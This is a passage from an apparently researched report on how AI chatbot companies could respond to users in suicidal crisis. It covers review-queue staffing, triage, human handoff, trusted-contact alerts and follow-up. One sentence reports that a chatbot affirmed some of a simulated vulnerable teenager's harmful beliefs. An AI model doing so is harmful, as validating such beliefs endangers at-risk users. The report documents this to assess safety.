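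Cases wait much less time with large teams because a reviewer is more likely to be free when a case arrives. A single team of 1,400 could handle the full workload of 134 cases a minute with almost no queue. But ChatGPT's users write in many languages, so a company would have to divide the work by language. If one reviewer handled a less common language alone and was busy 80% of the time, cases in that language would wait an average of 40 minutes.

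In the model, cases arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Real demand changes with the time of day, and a widely reported suicide could lead many people to write at the same time. A company that set its staffing by the weekly average would have its longest queues when the most people needed help.

### What triage can change

Triage puts the most urgent cases first. In the same model, if one case in ten is urgent and the five reviewers are busy 95% of the time, triage cuts the average wait for urgent cases from 35 minutes to about two and raises it for other cases from 35 to 39. The benefit depends on the software identifying the urgent cases correctly.

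In *Triage effectiveness*, Johansson, Fodor and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for measuring how well triage works. It gives 0% to a queue that treats people in order of arrival and 100% to perfect prioritisation. A patient who arrives tenth in the queue and is seen fifteenth scores −50%. They applied the scale to 463,209 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments and found that staff often changed the order after the first assessment. A company could score its review queue the same way, and let reviewers move a case up when the person sends a more alarming message.

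Evidence from an online forum suggests that triage software can't make up for a shortage of staff. Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, studied a system that sorted messages on ReachOut.com, an Australian support forum for young people. The median time until a moderator replied to a crisis message fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes after the system launched, and to 29 minutes after moderators received training.

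But when Milne and colleagues accounted for how busy the forum was and how many moderators were active, they found no significant effect of the software on response times for crisis messages. It did speed up replies to less urgent ones. The number of active moderators was the strongest predictor of whether a crisis message got a reply at all, and about 18% still got none after the training. The study included only 739 crisis messages, so it could have missed a real effect of the software.

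### What has to happen, and how soon

The chatbot has to give a sound reply within seconds, because no one else can respond that fast. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal intent in their first reply to a simulated teenage girl. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also affirmed some of her harmful beliefs. So there is good evidence that some current chatbots can ask promptly and directly, but the claim that asking delays an attempt is an inference, based mainly on research in clinics.

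Some people seem to calm down after talking to a chatbot. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, 16% said they simply went to sleep afterwards. One of them got frustrated that the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline, and never called. The study treats sleep as a sign of de-escalation, but nobody knows whether these people would have fallen asleep anyway. The study could also include only people who had survived.

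A live human should be available within minutes, because in the interval studies many attempts followed the first thought or the decision within half an hour. A staffed service can be that fast, at least in asking the first question, according to Supportiv's figures. After their last assessment question, Supportiv's moderators took an average of 245 seconds to send people at high risk to a page of crisis services. The standard deviation was 557 seconds, so some people must have waited much longer. The company's researchers say that no industry standard exists for this delay.

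Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggested to NPR that a trained person could join the chatbot conversation and ask what is going on. No trial has shown that this would prevent attempts. When Deisenhammer and colleagues asked the Innsbruck patients what would have stopped them, the answers were mostly vague, such as not having had the argument.

Such a service would also need more staff per person than a review team. If one in 100 of the 1.35 million accepted a conversation, and each conversation lasted 53 minutes, the average for a text exchange with the 988 Lifeline, about 71 counsellors would be busy at all hours. If one in ten accepted, about 710 would be.

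Many people wouldn't want to be connected to a human immediately. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people to rank six ways an AI could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Immediate connection to a human came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. The most popular option was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources.

In the survey, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the three responses that offered resources or a handoff an average of 1.30 places higher than the three that kept the conversation going. Among people with two or more signs of risk, the difference was only 0.07. The people most likely to need a human are therefore less keen on being passed to one. Fewer of them would probably leave the conversation if the chatbot offered the connection, explained it and kept talking to those who declined, instead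 of transferring everybody.

A trusted contact should be in touch within an hour of the first sign. Detection, reading and phoning are assumed to take 21 of those 60 minutes, which leaves at most 39 for the queue and the review, so OpenAI's target of under one hour for the review is too long. Swaminathan and colleagues measured a median of about ten minutes at Cerebral, which suggests that a much shorter target is realistic for a small service.

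The choice of an hour is a judgement. An hour is too long for many of the fastest crises, but it is short enough for the slower ones and close to the median length of a period of high intent in the Harvard surveys. Most of the Innsbruck patients had contact with somebody during the crisis, usually a partner, relative or friend and rarely a professional, which gives some support for relying on people the person knows. It is unknown whether a call prompted by a company's notice prevents attempts.

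Follow-up over days has the strongest evidence, mainly from the studies of calls and other live contact after emergency care. Beezhold and colleagues also cite a review in which active outreach after a hospital stay or self-harm reduced suicidal behaviour. The same contact may help someone who has only written to a chatbot, but that is an inference. A company would first need that person's permission and a service willing to make the calls.

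### If people have only minutes, is detection pointless?

Beezhold and colleagues argue that the time between decision and act is often so short that a clinician would have to be in the right place at exactly the right moment. They consider this unfeasible because few people even in the highest-risk groups die by suicide in a given year. They estimate that a perfect service would have to treat 100 of the highest-risk patients for a year to prevent two or three suicides.

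The argument holds for alerts to other people when someone acts within minutes and has given no earlier sign. But a chatbot is already in the conversation, so it doesn't have to find the person first. The argument also concerns the decision interval, and the intervention window can open long before the decision. Even without counting earlier conversations, the slowest quarter of the Indian sample had more than two hours.

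Early detection can also help someone prepare for a later crisis that leaves only minutes to act. If they mention suicidal thoughts while calm, the chatbot can help them write a safety plan, name a contact and put distance between themselves and a means of suicide. There may be no time to arrange these steps once a crisis begins.

Restricting access to means can protect people nobody has identified as at risk, so chatbot conversations can't replace it. Beezhold and colleagues cite the replacement of toxic coal gas in British homes between the 1950s and 1970s, which coincided with a fall in the overall suicide rate. They also cite a Finnish study in which the use of other methods gradually increased after such restrictions, so the benefit may not always last.

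### Would faster alerts be enough?

If OpenAI cut the queue and review from 60 minutes to 10, the total in the example would fall from 81 minutes to 31. That is close to the median in the Indian sample, so help could reach nearly half of those people in time if they wrote at their first suicidal thought.

But a fast alert helps only people for whom every other step works. Suppose that of 100 users who are going to attempt suicide, 50 write something detectable early enough, software flags 45 of those, and one in ten of the flagged users has named a trusted contact. Even an instant review could then help at most four or five people. If half of the flagged users had named a contact, the maximum would be 22 or 23. These proportions are guesses, but they show why getting more users to name a contact could matter more than faster review.

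Wilcox told NPR that a user can switch to an account with no trusted contact, and that a friend's refusal to be the contact could add to the user's distress.

The alert also has to lead to useful help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* found that people were open to help but overwhelmingly wary of the human services available to them, so faster alerts could lead some of them to stop disclosing. Reviewers who have two minutes to decide may also make more mistakes than those who have ten. A company that shortens its review time would need to check whether its alerts are still accurate and whether users accept the help that follows.
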